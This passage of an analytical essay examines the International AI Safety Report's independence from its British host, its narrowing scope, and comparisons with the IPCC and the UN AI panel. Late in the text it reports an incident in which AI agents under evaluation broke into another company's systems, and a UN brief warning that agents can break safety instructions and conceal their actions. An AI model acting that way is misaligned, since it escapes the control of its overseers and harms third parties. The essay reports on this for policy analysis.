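He also found that the frameworks had no clear method for deciding how much risk was acceptable, and often did not connect what a model could do with the harm it might cause. Even leading firms often had no system for linking real incidents to their safety documents. His examples of official frameworks came from the EU, China, the G7 and OECD, South Korea, and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, but not from Britain, which had no such framework of its own.

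The second Key Update contains the best evidence in the text against steering. It came out nine months after AISI changed its name, and it questioned whether companies keep the same kind of promises that Britain was relying on. Because the update was short, leaving out one study would have been easy to do and hard to detect.

The executive summary of the 2026 edition is gentler. It says that most efforts to manage risk remain voluntary and that a few jurisdictions are turning some practices into legal requirements. It does not mention the record of inconsistent promises or repeat the phrase about what regulators can require. Summaries have to leave things out, and this one still warns that the pace of development can create pressure to put speed before safety. But someone who read only the summary would think better of voluntary commitments than someone who had read the Key Update.

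### Growth and the ministers' forewords

The British government's change of priorities is easiest to see in the foreword, which it wrote itself. Kyle and the French minister Clara Chappaz co-signed the foreword to the 2025 edition. They were already enthusiastic about growth, and called AI "the defining opportunity of our generation". But they also hoped that governments would "master the risks of AI", and insisted that nobody would adopt the technology without safety, because "safety brings trust!"

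Narayan's foreword to the 2026 edition does not contain the word "risk", and "safety" appears only in the Report's title and in his job title, Minister for AI and Online Safety. He presents the Report as a way to "build trust, enable adoption" and bring prosperity, and praises AISI for driving innovative research. Kyle and Chappaz had used the trust argument to explain why safety was necessary, whereas Narayan makes it without discussing safety.

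His Indian counterpart, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote more about danger in the same volume. He called the world's frameworks for managing risk "still immature" and asked governments to fill the gaps in them alongside innovation. He also listed concentration of power among the edition's subjects, although the section on market concentration had been removed.

Bengio's foreword also changed. He thanked the British government in 2025 but does not mention it in 2026. Perhaps he thought he had thanked it enough, or preferred to keep the host out of a document meant for many countries.

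The scientific text is much less optimistic than Narayan, though it has moved slightly in his direction. Both editions argue that people can enjoy AI's benefits only if its risks are managed. The 2026 executive summary adds that harms "can erode trust and impede adoption", which treats slow adoption as a problem. The 2026 edition also says the key challenge for labour policy is to gain the productivity benefits of AI without serious harm to workers. The 2025 edition put more weight on inequality and on support for people who lost their jobs.

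These changes are small, and many economists would write the same without prompting from a ministry. Other passages would not have helped a government promote AI. In the first Key Update, Bengio reported that the best agents finished only 30% of the tasks at a simulated software firm. He also cited a study of 16 experienced programmers who took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI tools.

### Why the scope narrowed

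The text alone cannot reveal why a subject disappeared. It can only fit some explanations better than others.

The British government's priorities explain much of what changed. Ministers had moved bias out of AISI's main work, and discussion of AI's energy use or copyright disputes did not help a government that wanted new data centres and good relations with developers. Keeping the sections on crime also fits those priorities. But if the government had been able to remove bias, energy use and copyright for political reasons, it would probably have removed the passages about jobs and voluntary commitments too.

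Bengio explains in his foreword that a narrower Report complements other efforts, including the UN's new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The timing raises some doubt about this explanation. In January 2025 Bengio wrote that the scope of any future reports was "not yet decided". Planning for the next edition ran from February, the month Britain renamed AISI, to July, and the UN General Assembly created its panel only in August. However, governments had been negotiating over the panel before August, and Bengio could have settled the scope after July.

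The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI took up some of what the Report had dropped. Its *Preliminary Report*, published in July 2026, has seven areas of study, including one that covers environmental effects and another on human rights, information and democracy. It also covers security, the economy and human autonomy, so it overlaps with much of what the Report kept. Adding a section on autonomy to the 2026 edition was an odd choice if the main aim was to avoid duplication. But that edition was finished before the UN panel had published anything, so its writers could only guess what the panel would cover.

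Bengio's concerns are another possible reason. He has spent years warning about dangerous capabilities and loss of control, and he kept this emphasis when he became co-chair of the UN panel. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), he warned at the launch that science could not guarantee that AI would not cause "catastrophic harm". His co-chair, Maria Ressa, warned that the forces driving AI forward were not the ones that would deliver its benefits.

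The 2026 edition contains a more specific trace of the interests of its Chair, Bengio. Among the possible responses to loss of control, it describes research into AI systems that make predictions without pursuing goals of their own and could help oversee less trustworthy agents. LawZero, Bengio's non-profit, is trying to build such systems. The 2025 section did not mention the idea, although it referred readers elsewhere for most of its discussion of remedies. The 2026 passage is only two sentences long and the research is relevant, but the passage matches Bengio's work more closely than anything in the text matches a minister's speech.

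Bengio's interests alone cannot explain the change, because he held similar views when he led the much broader 2025 edition. But his team was largely different by 2026, and only 13 of the 28 people in the 2025 writing group wrote for the new edition. Those who left included Emma Strubell, known for measuring the energy that AI models use, and Deborah Raji, known for exposing bias in facial recognition. The newcomers included two writers from Forethought, a research group concerned with the transition to advanced AI, and one from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Bengio chose the writers, so the new team may reflect his preferences, but a team recruited for a narrower report would look much the same no matter who had decided to narrow it.

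Bengio and AISI both cared about dangerous capabilities, manipulation and loss of control, and overall the changes fit those concerns better than they fit British ministers' growth agenda. Neither needed to pressure the other to put those subjects first. These shared concerns would still have influenced the Report, but it is impossible to tell from the text whether that influence came from the host, the Chair or the research they both read.

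Bengio cites "extensive consultation", but the people he consulted could have raised any of these reasons, so it is not really a separate explanation. He has not published an account of the consultation, which might settle the matter, or said what other scopes they considered or whether anyone objected. Ireland's nominee, for one, had asked for a broader Report in his 2024 dissent.

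## What critics and contributors say about the Report

Bengio has not published an account of his consultation, but other people, including some who worked on the Report, have published opinions of it. Very little of their criticism is about British influence. Most is about the Report's quality, specifically what it covers, whose knowledge it uses and how quickly it appears.

Pouget and colleagues published the most detailed criticism that touches on the host's power in August 2024, three months after the interim version. They wrote that Britain had "unilaterally established the procedures" for the Report. The British government says the Chair and the Panel agreed on them. Both could be right if officials drafted the procedures and the Chair and the Panel then accepted them.

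Pouget and colleagues objected that too few countries had shaped the process, but they did not allege interference with the text. They noted that Britain's rules gave the Chair full editorial control, and they wanted independent academics to have the same control over any successor, with governments doing little more than endorsing its list of questions. They also wanted the successor to have a permanent home, long-term funding and a lasting mandate, which implies that the Report lacked institutional independence.

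At least five of that paper's 24 authors have worked on the Report. Kwan Yee Ng had already helped write the interim version, Scott Singer became a writer for the 2026 edition, and Matthijs Maas and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh were informal reviewers of that edition. Claire Dennis, one of the paper's two lead authors, seems to have joined the Secretariat, because Mila's list of authors for the first Key Update puts her among AISI's staff. Recruiting critics probably improved the Report, but it left fewer well-informed people outside the process to criticise it.

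Other critics have questioned the kind of institution that hosts the Secretariat. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) summarised complaints about the British, American and Japanese institutes. Some analysts thought the institutes were so specialised that they might neglect fairness and bias, and that their closeness to AI companies might affect their impartiality. The paper appeared in October 2024, before Kyle told Parliament that bias was not central to AISI's work. The 2025 edition, which AISI staff were helping to finish when the paper appeared, still covered bias, so the institute's narrow focus cannot fully explain why the 2026 edition dropped the subject.

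Outsiders do not always see the Report as independent. When Princeton's school of public affairs publicised its researchers' contributions in February 2025, Ali (2025), in *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*, called it a "U.K. government report". China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, was more generous a year later. Xu (2026), in *Experts examine AI's potential risks*, described the contributors as more than 100 experts "nominated or supported by" over 30 countries, although governments had nominated only the Panel. The article also highlighted the Report's discussion of China's own safety framework, which may help explain the friendly coverage.

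Critics have been more direct about the UN Panel. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the report left the nature of the Panel's independence unresolved. Nobody seems to have published a similar challenge to the International AI Safety Report.

### Whether the writers share Bengio's worries

*A summary of what's in the 2025 International AI Safety Report* (Knott, 2025) describes Bengio, who chooses the Report's writers, as "vocal on the importance of AI safety". No named critic seems to have accused him in print of filling the team with people who fear a catastrophe, though one easily could. The 2026 list of contributors allows a rough check of whether he has.

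About eight of the 33 writers work for organisations mainly concerned with serious risks from AI, such as SaferAI, Apollo Research and Forethought. Most of the others work at universities and research institutes, and their affiliations are weak evidence of their opinions. The senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known scientists to warn that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton and dismisses such warnings, is not a senior adviser.

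But the list does include prominent sceptics. Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser, and Sayash Kapoor, a writer on both full editions, co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*, a book about exaggerated claims for AI. Kapoor told Ali that in recent years the debate had moved away from evidence and toward "speculation and existential risks". But he called the Report an important overview of the evidence, and saw its value in showing where experts with "wildly different opinions" agreed and differed.

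Kapoor also led the 2025 edition's section on open models, where he argued that researchers should measure marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what people could already do without it. He gave the example of a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that had appeared to show a language model helping people make a biological weapon. He said all the information involved was also on Wikipedia. A Chair who wanted only alarming material would probably not have given Kapoor that section or invited him back for the next edition.

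The list is less reassuring about Britain, because 11 of the 33 writers work for organisations based there, including the universities of Oxford and Cambridge, the Alan Turing Institute and the think tank Demos. Only Nicole Wheeler, at ARIA, works directly for a government agency, although the Turing Institute also relies heavily on public money. A high number is not surprising, since Britain has a large share of the world's AI safety researchers. Still, the proportion is twice as high as among the advisers, four of whom are based in Britain out of 24.

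### Technical remedies and speculative harms

In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the Report's first full edition, Roel Dobbe calls its main conclusions "quite comprehensive and informative" but objects that it treats safety too much as an engineering problem and focuses mainly on technical ways of reducing risk. He cites the Report's own statement that the best available methods often have serious limitations and offer none of the numerical guarantees found in other safety-critical fields. He thinks this should alarm policymakers and lead them to think about safety differently.

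He also separates reliability from safety. A diagnostic system could work consistently, and so be reliable, yet still harm patients if a hospital used it on people it was never designed for. Better engineering of the model would not fix that, because the problem is how the hospital uses it.

Bengio does not seem to have replied in public, but Dobbe was an informal reviewer of the 2026 edition, and the coverage broadened. The interim version's final chapter was called "Technical approaches to mitigate risks". In 2026 the chapter is called "Risk management", and it covers institutional challenges and society's resilience as well as technical safeguards. Stephen Casper, one of the writers, made a similar point at a seminar in Washington that February. According to Xu, he said that the main bottlenecks for open models included governance and risk management as well as unsolved technical problems.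 This doesn't show that Dobbe caused the change, but the change partly addresses his objection.

The complaint about speculation usually concerns the whole field. Brookings' *A new writing series re-envisioning AI safety through global majority perspectives* describes the dominant discussion of AI safety as Western and as often favouring "abstract future scenarios" over urgent harms to marginalised people. At the India summit in February 2026, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, made a practical version of this argument while discussing how South-East Asian countries should evaluate AI. According to the transcript in Digital Watch, she warned that politicians would lose interest if the conversation felt "too theoretical" and neglected what angered their voters, such as harmful AI-generated images of women and children.

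Ciarán Seoighe, who found the Report's tone too negative in 2024, is the only person known to have made a related complaint through its own procedures. The writers have since answered that the evidence for their concerns has grown stronger. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that Bengio said at the launch of the 2026 edition that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". Clare told the Washington seminar that the team now had far more data and concrete cases to use. This answer is fair on deception and cyberattacks, where the 2026 edition reports new experiments and real incidents. It does not address the complaint that pressing harms get too little attention, because bias was already well documented when the Report dropped it.

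### The voice of poorer countries

In 2024 Pouget and colleagues observed that only a few dozen countries, most of them rich, had taken part in the Report. They added that many countries worry more about missing out on AI than about the dangers of the most advanced systems, so a report limited to those dangers could seem to them to reflect someone else's priorities.

Liz Orembo, of the policy institute Research ICT Africa, has since made a more fundamental criticism of the safety agenda, though she does not mention the Report. *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) distinguishes model risks, which come from what a system can do, from deployment risks, which come from how institutions use it. Her examples of deployment risks include credit scoring that shuts informal workers out of borrowing and medical translation that fails in a language nobody tested.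 A model that passes every test for dangerous capabilities could still cause these harms.

Her model risks are close to what the 2026 edition calls emerging risks. The edition contains some of what she asks for, including a section on reliability and a warning that models do worse in less common languages. But credit scoring and unfair welfare decisions would have belonged mainly in the section on bias.

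The Panel includes Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, and the reviewers include the African Centre for Technology Studies. But none of the 33 writers gives an affiliation in Africa, Latin America or South Asia, and Kwan Yee Ng's employer, Concordia AI in Beijing, seems to be the only one outside Europe and North America.

Orembo does not think more seats would solve the problem, because African countries also need institutions that can produce their own evidence. The Report synthesises existing studies, so if nobody has tested a model in a Kenyan clinic, even fair-minded writers have no results from one to cite. Wealthy countries with well-funded institutes, Britain above all, will supply more of the evidence without putting pressure on anyone.

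Some people connected with the Report have started to work elsewhere on the Global South's underrepresentation in AI safety. Urvashi Aneja, whose Digital Futures Lab reviewed the 2026 edition, opened the launch of a research network for the Global South at the India summit. According to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network*, she said the region remained underrepresented in the world's safety institutions even as its hospitals, schools and governments adopted AI quickly. Balaraman Ravindran, India's nominee for the interim version of the Report, also spoke.

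In his closing note to the interim version, Bengio conceded that the team had covered many important issues only briefly or not at all. He wanted the next report to deal more fully with the global AI divide and the environment. The 2025 edition has sections on both, but the 2026 edition has neither.

### Neutrality and speed

Bengio has come closest to criticising the ban on policy recommendations. At the India summit he called the ban "a great mandate" to start from, but said a step was missing between the Report and political decisions. He suggested that scientists, economists and social scientists set out reasonable options for governments, including doing nothing, and explain the likely consequences of each without choosing between them.

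Alondra Nelson, a senior adviser who spoke at the same session, defended the Report's current approach. She said that governments have different concerns, so the Report should establish what researchers know and leave policy direction to others. She pointed out that its sections already end with remarks on what the science might mean for policymakers. But she also said that "we all know what needs to be done" and hoped that the evidence would give politicians "stronger political spines". In her view, the obstacle was a lack of political will, which a list of options would not fix.

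Bengio's suggestion would make the Report more useful, but it would also give British officials more reason to interfere than they have under the present rule. A comparison of voluntary and compulsory testing would directly assess the host government's policy, and its officials would care a great deal about which options the writers included and how they described the costs.

The Report's leaders have conceded the criticism that it is too slow, and they introduced the Key Updates in response. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in Transformer in October 2025 that AI was advancing "far too fast for a single annual report". The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from more than 100 fields, had risen from about 5% to about 25% since January. The length of software tasks that the best systems could complete half the time had grown from about 40 minutes in January to over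 two hours in August.

Even a timely report may have little effect. Knott, a computer scientist at Victoria University of Wellington, noted that the first full edition was supposed to inform discussion at the Paris summit, and added, "As we saw, that didn't happen!" Delegates had less than two weeks to read nearly 300 pages, and the French hosts and the Trump administration had other priorities. This is a criticism of the Report's influence, not of its independence.

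More frequent reports could weaken one of the checks on the host, since reviewers would have less time with each draft. Pouget and colleagues described the general problem that including more people makes a process slower. The Key Updates kept the Panel, but they are short and cover only selected subjects, so whoever selects the subjects has more influence over each Update.

### Bengio as Chair and as researcher

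Bengio tries to keep his own opinions separate from the Report. In a February 2026 interview with Transformer, he spoke as a researcher rather than as Chair when he said that countries had a rational interest in an international agreement on AI, as they had with nuclear weapons. He also spoke as a researcher when he said "I really don't know" in answer to whether anyone would solve alignment before AI transformed society.

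Elsewhere in the interview he said, without any such qualification, that progress was outpacing people's ability to manage the risks, and that this "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers". He was not making a recommendation, but few listeners would think he was advising policymakers to wait.

Bengio's personal views have been plain since at least July 2024, when he wrote of extreme risks from AI, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, that people were "still not taking them seriously enough". He based part of his case on the precautionary principle, which the Report's interim version had also invoked. The overlap suggests that his reasoning as a researcher influenced the Report, though other contributors may have shared it.

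One of his remarks to Transformer suggests that he did not simply shape the 2026 edition around his own interests. He complained that people paid too little attention to how AI could create monopolies or help politicians entrench their power, yet the edition he was launching had just dropped its section on market concentration. He may have thought that the UN Panel would cover the subject better, or deferred to someone he consulted, but he evidently considered the subject important.

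In India, Bengio admitted that he, like everyone, was biased, and said the work therefore needed a group of people who could catch one another's mistakes. He described scientific rigour as making only claims that the team could defend very strongly. This is a good rule for preventing exaggeration, but it is much less useful against the host's influence, because every sentence in a report can be true even if the host has persuaded the writers to leave out a subject.

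### Testimony about British pressure

Bengio's most specific statement about the host is still that it agreed to the scientists' "complete independence". He wrote this in forewords that predate AISI's change of name, and his foreword to the 2026 edition does not repeat it. Bengio and colleagues give an assurance of full discretion in that edition, but it does not describe how British officials behaved.

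The lead writers have added little about their independence from governments. In the article announcing the first Key Update, Clare and Prunkl, with Bengio, presented the "backing of 30 countries" as a strength. Clare spoke in Washington about the Report's purpose and evidence, but Xu reports no comment from him on relations with officials.

Other contributors have praised the process. Nelson said in India that she stayed involved because the Report covered a broad set of risks under Bengio, and she was pleased that it still did, even though the new edition had a narrower scope. She had served in the American government and had no obvious need to please the British one. Adam Beaumont, AISI's director, called the Report "objective, independent" and pointed to his institute's work for the Secretariat. His praise carries less weight because his own staff helped run the process.

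No one involved in the process seems to have said publicly that British officials pressed for a change to the text. That is only slight evidence that they didn't. Panel members work for or represent governments, and contributors see drafts in confidence. AISI's staff are civil servants, who must not disclose official information even after they leave. Bengio would have to criticise a government he advises. The Report's other writers could speak more freely, but might never learn that an official's advice to the Chair had led to an edit.

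The silence of former writers and advisers means a little more. Many of them hold secure academic posts outside Britain, and some, such as Emma Strubell and Deborah Raji, are experts on subjects that the 2026 edition dropped. They would have had little to lose by reporting a blatant attempt to censor their work on the 2025 edition. But they left the writing group before the team wrote the 2026 edition, so they may know no more than other readers about why those subjects were dropped.

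## How similar bodies are protected and where the Report could go

After finishing an assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) publishes the earlier drafts, the comments that governments and experts made on them, and the writers' replies. Readers who want to know why a subject disappeared from a report can look there for the reason. Reviewers sent more than 78,000 comments on the first part of the IPCC's latest full assessment.

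The British government wrote in its January 2025 press release, *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, that the IPCC's work had inspired the Report. The UN Panel is now a closer comparison than the IPCC, since it also reviews research on AI and Bengio co-chairs it.

| | The Report | IPCC | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the authors | The Chair, whom British ministers appoint | Scientists whom governments elect, mostly from governments' nominations | The UN General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
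| Who approves the text | The Chair | Governments, line by line for the summaries | The Panel itself |
| Who pays | Britain, with help in kind from others | Many governments, through a shared fund | Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund |
| Who runs the secretariat | AISI and Mila | The World Meteorological Organization, a UN agency | The UN's digital technology office, with staff from other UN bodies |
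| How contributors declare interests | Affiliations only, with no public register | Confidential forms, which a standing committee reviews | No published declarations as of July 2026 |
| Whether comments on drafts are public | No, except two dissents in 2024 | Yes, with the writers' replies | Not as of July 2026 |

### What governments gain and lose by approving a text

Governments have much more power over the IPCC than over the Report. All member states meet in a plenary that sets the IPCC's rules, according to Oweke's *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The states also help to choose the IPCC's questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries for policymakers. The experts assess the evidence and write the reports.

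Delegates and authors go through the summary one sentence at a time at an approval meeting. Any government can object, and approval requires consensus. The authors can refuse a change that the underlying chapters do not support. Governments accept those chapters as a whole, without negotiating each line.

A government that has agreed to every sentence of a summary cannot easily dismiss it later as the work of foreigners or activists. It has accepted the findings, though it has not promised to act on them. In return, it gets to bargain over the wording. In 2014 the economist Robert Stavins, who helped lead a chapter on international cooperation, complained in an open letter that governments had removed almost everything controversial from the matching part of the summary. The chapter itself remained, but far fewer people read the chapters than the summary.

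Unlike the IPCC, the Report leaves its wording under Bengio's control and does not bind the governments on its Expert Advisory Panel to anything. The United States could therefore comment on drafts of the 2026 edition and then withdraw without publicly disputing any sentence. Under the IPCC's procedure, it would have had to explain its objections to the other governments, but it could also have blocked the summary until its objections were met.

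Line-by-line approval would have exposed some kinds of British pressure. A British delegate who wanted a softer passage on voluntary commitments would have had to ask for it in front of some thirty other delegations. But approval would not have revealed advice AISI staff had given the Chair months earlier, and it would have given every government a power that none has under the Report's rules.

It would also have been slow. Oweke says the IPCC's cycle takes six to seven years and its biodiversity counterpart's takes three, while the Report's leaders found even a one-year cycle too long. Oweke also thinks approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

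The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a compromise for the UN in which experts would draft the annual report and a separate advisory council could review it and add footnotes. This resembles the right of dissent in the Report's own rules and has the same weakness, because footnotes record only objections that failed to change the text.

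### The IPCC's money and conflict-of-interest rules

The Report could copy the IPCC's funding more easily than its approval process. Governments pay voluntarily into a shared trust fund, and the IPCC does not pay its authors, who usually hold jobs elsewhere. Britain could stop contributing without ending an IPCC assessment, and no government's payment is tied to a particular chapter.

This protection has a gap, though. Each of the IPCC's working groups has a technical support unit, whose staff coordinate the drafting much as the Report's Secretariat does. Although the IPCC has 195 member governments, individual governments usually pay for these units. In February 2025 NASA, the American space agency, ended the contract for staff supporting one of the units, but the IPCC continued its work.

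The IPCC is stricter than the Report about conflicts of interest but not especially open about them. Its authors declare their interests in confidence, and a standing committee reviews the declarations. Tucker and colleagues compare the IPCC with the European Medicines Agency, which has a searchable public database of experts' declarations, and the World Health Organization, which discloses interests before meetings and reports.

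A confidential system would require someone other than Bengio and the British government to consider whether his seat on AISI's advisory board mattered, but it would not let an outsider check his ties to the institute.

### How the UN Panel was set up

The UN Panel took several years to create. A group of UN advisers recommended it in September 2024, and governments wrote it into the Global Digital Compact, their agreement on digital technology, according to AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025). The General Assembly established it by resolution on 26 August 2025. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) noted that critics and supporters were soon calling it an "IPCC for AI".

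The nickname is misleading, because governments do not approve the UN Panel's findings. Their main power is over its membership. More than 2,600 people applied through an open call, according to Digital Watch's *Independent UN AI panel formed to guide evidence-based global governance*, and the Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed 40 of them. The resolution requires a balance of regions and of men and women. The regional requirement addresses a weakness of the Report, whose 2026 writing team included nobody with an affiliation in Africa, Latin America or South Asia.

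Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel* (2026) reported that the General Assembly approved the list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Russia, China and the European allies of the United States voted in favour. The United States had declined to back the Report the week before. The UN Panel had not yet written anything, so the United States cannot have been objecting to its text. That makes it a little more likely that the American objection to the Report was also about international assessments in general.

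The members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026 and published their preliminary report on 1 July. Their central warning was that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. They also described an "evidence challenge", very close to the "evidence dilemma" in the Report's 2026 edition, in which proof of a danger may arrive too late for governments to act on it.

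In September the UN Panel published its first thematic brief, a type of paper that is shorter and gets less scientific scrutiny than an annual report. It examined an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), quotes Bengio as saying that three conditions researchers had long worried about had now come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it.

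The brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. It says the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It also warns of a more serious problem, that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they have done. It does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat the uncertainty as reassuring.

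A UN body was therefore able to publish an unwelcome analysis of a named American developer within months of the incident. A British host might have been more nervous about such a paper, because AISI depends on developers' goodwill. This can't be checked, because the Report's team does not seem to have written one.

### Whether the UN Panel is more independent

Governments disagreed about how much influence they should have over the UN Panel. Oweke writes that developing countries wanted a loose link that would let governments give administrative guidance, and more say over nominations, while richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. He had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, so he knows the talks well but was not neutral.

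There was more agreement about keeping technology companies at a distance, but four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology firms. The Report's recruiters had tried to avoid such ties by barring company employees from applying to write the first edition.

Governments also wanted to protect the UN Panel from the UN itself, whose agencies compete for money and responsibility over AI. They wanted the secretariat to provide only administrative and logistical help, and according to Oweke they were unwilling to give the job to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. They preferred a working group that draws on several agencies.

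By September, however, that office was coordinating the secretariat, which also had members from the UN's telecommunications agency and UNESCO. The UN Panel's announcement describes the staff's role as "enabling", but the role includes "other substantive support as requested by the Panel". The staff may therefore do more than logistics, and they work for an office with its own policy aims. AISI's advisory role in the Report raises much the same problem, though a UN office has no national AI industry to promote.

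The UN Panel also started with fewer rules than the Report. Governments could not agree on detailed principles and, as Oweke describes it, adopted a vague resolution out of expediency. The two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs had to write the procedures and then apply them. At the IPCC, the plenary writes the rules and a separate bureau administers them. The British government's 33 clauses have many gaps, but it published them before the Report's interim version came out.

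Tucker and colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden made the strongest case against the UN Panel a week after its preliminary report. They identified its funders as three governments and a private fund, but found no information on the amounts, any conditions, or the split between money and help in kind. They could not tell whether governments filtered the findings or whether the UN Panel set its own agenda. They stressed that this was "not evidence of capture", but objected that the public had to take the scientists' independence on trust.

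They also objected that the report smoothed over disagreement, with only a note that "no member endorses every point". The International AI Safety Report does somewhat better because it describes the main scientific disputes and its rules allow recorded dissents.

There seems to have been no direct reply. The September announcement answers one of their questions by stating that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". It does not cover members' interests or the terms of the funding. The UN's digital office handled press enquiries for the announcement, so the assurance comes from the host, as did the British government's claim that it had no influence over the Report.

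The Umeå researchers thought the preliminary report emphasized frontier AI and catastrophic risk over the everyday harms of existing systems, and that this matched the research agendas of some of the UN Panel's most prominent members. They did not name anyone, but Bengio is an obvious candidate. Critics had made a similar complaint about the Report and about AI safety generally. If the same emphasis appears in the work of a body that Britain does not host, British influence is not needed to explain it in the Report.

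The UN Panel's preliminary report covers the environment and human rights, which the Report's 2026 edition left out, so Bengio's involvement does not necessarily lead to a narrow scope. But governments had asked the UN Panel to assess AI's opportunities and impacts as well as its risks, and Bengio had to satisfy a co-chair and 38 other members.

Moving the Report to the UN would end its most awkward arrangement, in which one government pays for it, employs most of its Secretariat and comments on its drafts. The move alone would not produce published comments on drafts, a register of interests or a secretariat without policy aims. Tucker and colleagues want the UN to pool its funding, so that no donor's money is tied to a particular output, and to put a firewall between the scientists and the secretariat. The Report would need both safeguards under any host.

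### Britain's promise of a long-term home

Britain became the Report's host because it had hosted the Bletchley Park summit. Kyle told Parliament in January 2025 that "as host of the Summit" Britain had commissioned the work and provided the Secretariat. By then South Korea had hosted a second summit and France was about to host a third, so this reason was becoming less convincing.

The government's press release that day presented the arrangement as temporary, with Britain providing the Secretariat "until a suitable long-term international home is agreed". The release set no deadline and did not specify who had to agree. Talks under the Global Digital Compact and in the Network of AI Safety Institutes would inform the decision, along with other forums and consultations. Clara Chappaz, the French minister, said in the same release that the work "must be perpetuated in the long term".

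A year later, when the 2026 edition came out, the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report still described the Secretariat as based in AISI. In July 2026, AISI itself moved to the Cabinet Office.

As of early December 2026, no one seems to have publicly announced a new host for the Report, a third edition, a chair to lead that edition or money to pay for it. Bengio's announced term covered only 2025, and the last known contract with Mila ended in March 2026.

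None of this proves that the Report has ended, since people could be working on it without a public announcement, as they were in early 2025. But governments that rely on the Report do not know whether to expect another edition, and anyone working on it has reason to stay on good terms with the Cabinet Office.

British ministers have emphasised other international work on AI. When the House of Lords discussed global AI governance in June 2026, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a DSIT minister, listed the summits, the G7, the UN and partnerships with other countries' AI institutes as the ways Britain was working with others. She did not mention the Report, but this is only slight evidence of neglect, since nobody had asked her about it. In October the AI minister, Narayan (2026), said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that AI would be a central focus of Britain's G20 presidency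 and that AISI would help to shape a shared understanding of technical standards.

### Where the Report could go

The UN is the most obvious home for the Report, but it has set up a rival panel with its own members, staff and annual report. The panel came out of the Global Digital Compact, to which Britain had looked for guidance on the Report's future. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) described its preliminary report as "the first global, independent scientific assessment of AI opportunities, risks and impacts". The claim to be first is defensible only because the Report concentrates on risks.

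The Report and the UN Panel could still divide the work. Bengio said the 2026 edition was narrower so that it would complement bodies such as the UN Panel, and a technical review of frontier risks could feed into the UN's broader one. The Report might then survive as a specialist study. But it might also look redundant, particularly now that the UN Panel has published its own paper on loss of control.

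Moving the Report to the Network of AI Safety Institutes would be a smaller step. The network's members have the technical knowledge, and several could share the cost. But AISI is one of the strongest members, so Britain would probably keep much of its influence. The other institutes also depend on their governments, as Pouget and colleagues warned.

The OECD, which already contributes to the Report, could also run a secretariat. But its members are mostly rich countries, so this would do little to satisfy those who think the Report reflects rich countries' concerns.

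Bengio's position makes any choice harder. The UN Panel's first comprehensive report is due for the second Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in New York in May 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) urged the meeting's organisers to use the UN Panel's work as a "trusted scientific compass". If Bengio also led a third edition of the Report, he would be producing two reviews of much the same research within a few months, on top of his work at LawZero. Governments would also get two supposedly separate assessments on which the same scientist had a large influence.

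If Yoshua Bengio stepped down as Chair, the Report would lose the protection his standing gives it against its host. A less famous successor would have the same formal powers but might find it harder to use them. Unless the government changes its practice, a British minister would choose that successor, possibly without a competition.

Britain's reasons for wanting influence have changed too. In 2025 a ministry promoting growth might have preferred a more optimistic Report. Burnham now wants other countries to join his Manchester Compact, and an edition full of warnings about loss of control would help him persuade them. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks Britain can lead on AI guardrails but needs the support of the United States and China. Neither country is likely to be persuaded by a scientific review that looks like part of a British campaign.

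The British government could make the Report more independent without waiting for a new host. After each edition, it could publish the comments on drafts, including those from its own officials, so that outsiders could see what the officials had asked for. It could also ask contributors to declare their interests, let the Expert Advisory Panel choose the next Chair, and commit its own money for several years at a time. It could invite other governments to pay into a common fund, the only one of these steps that would need their money.
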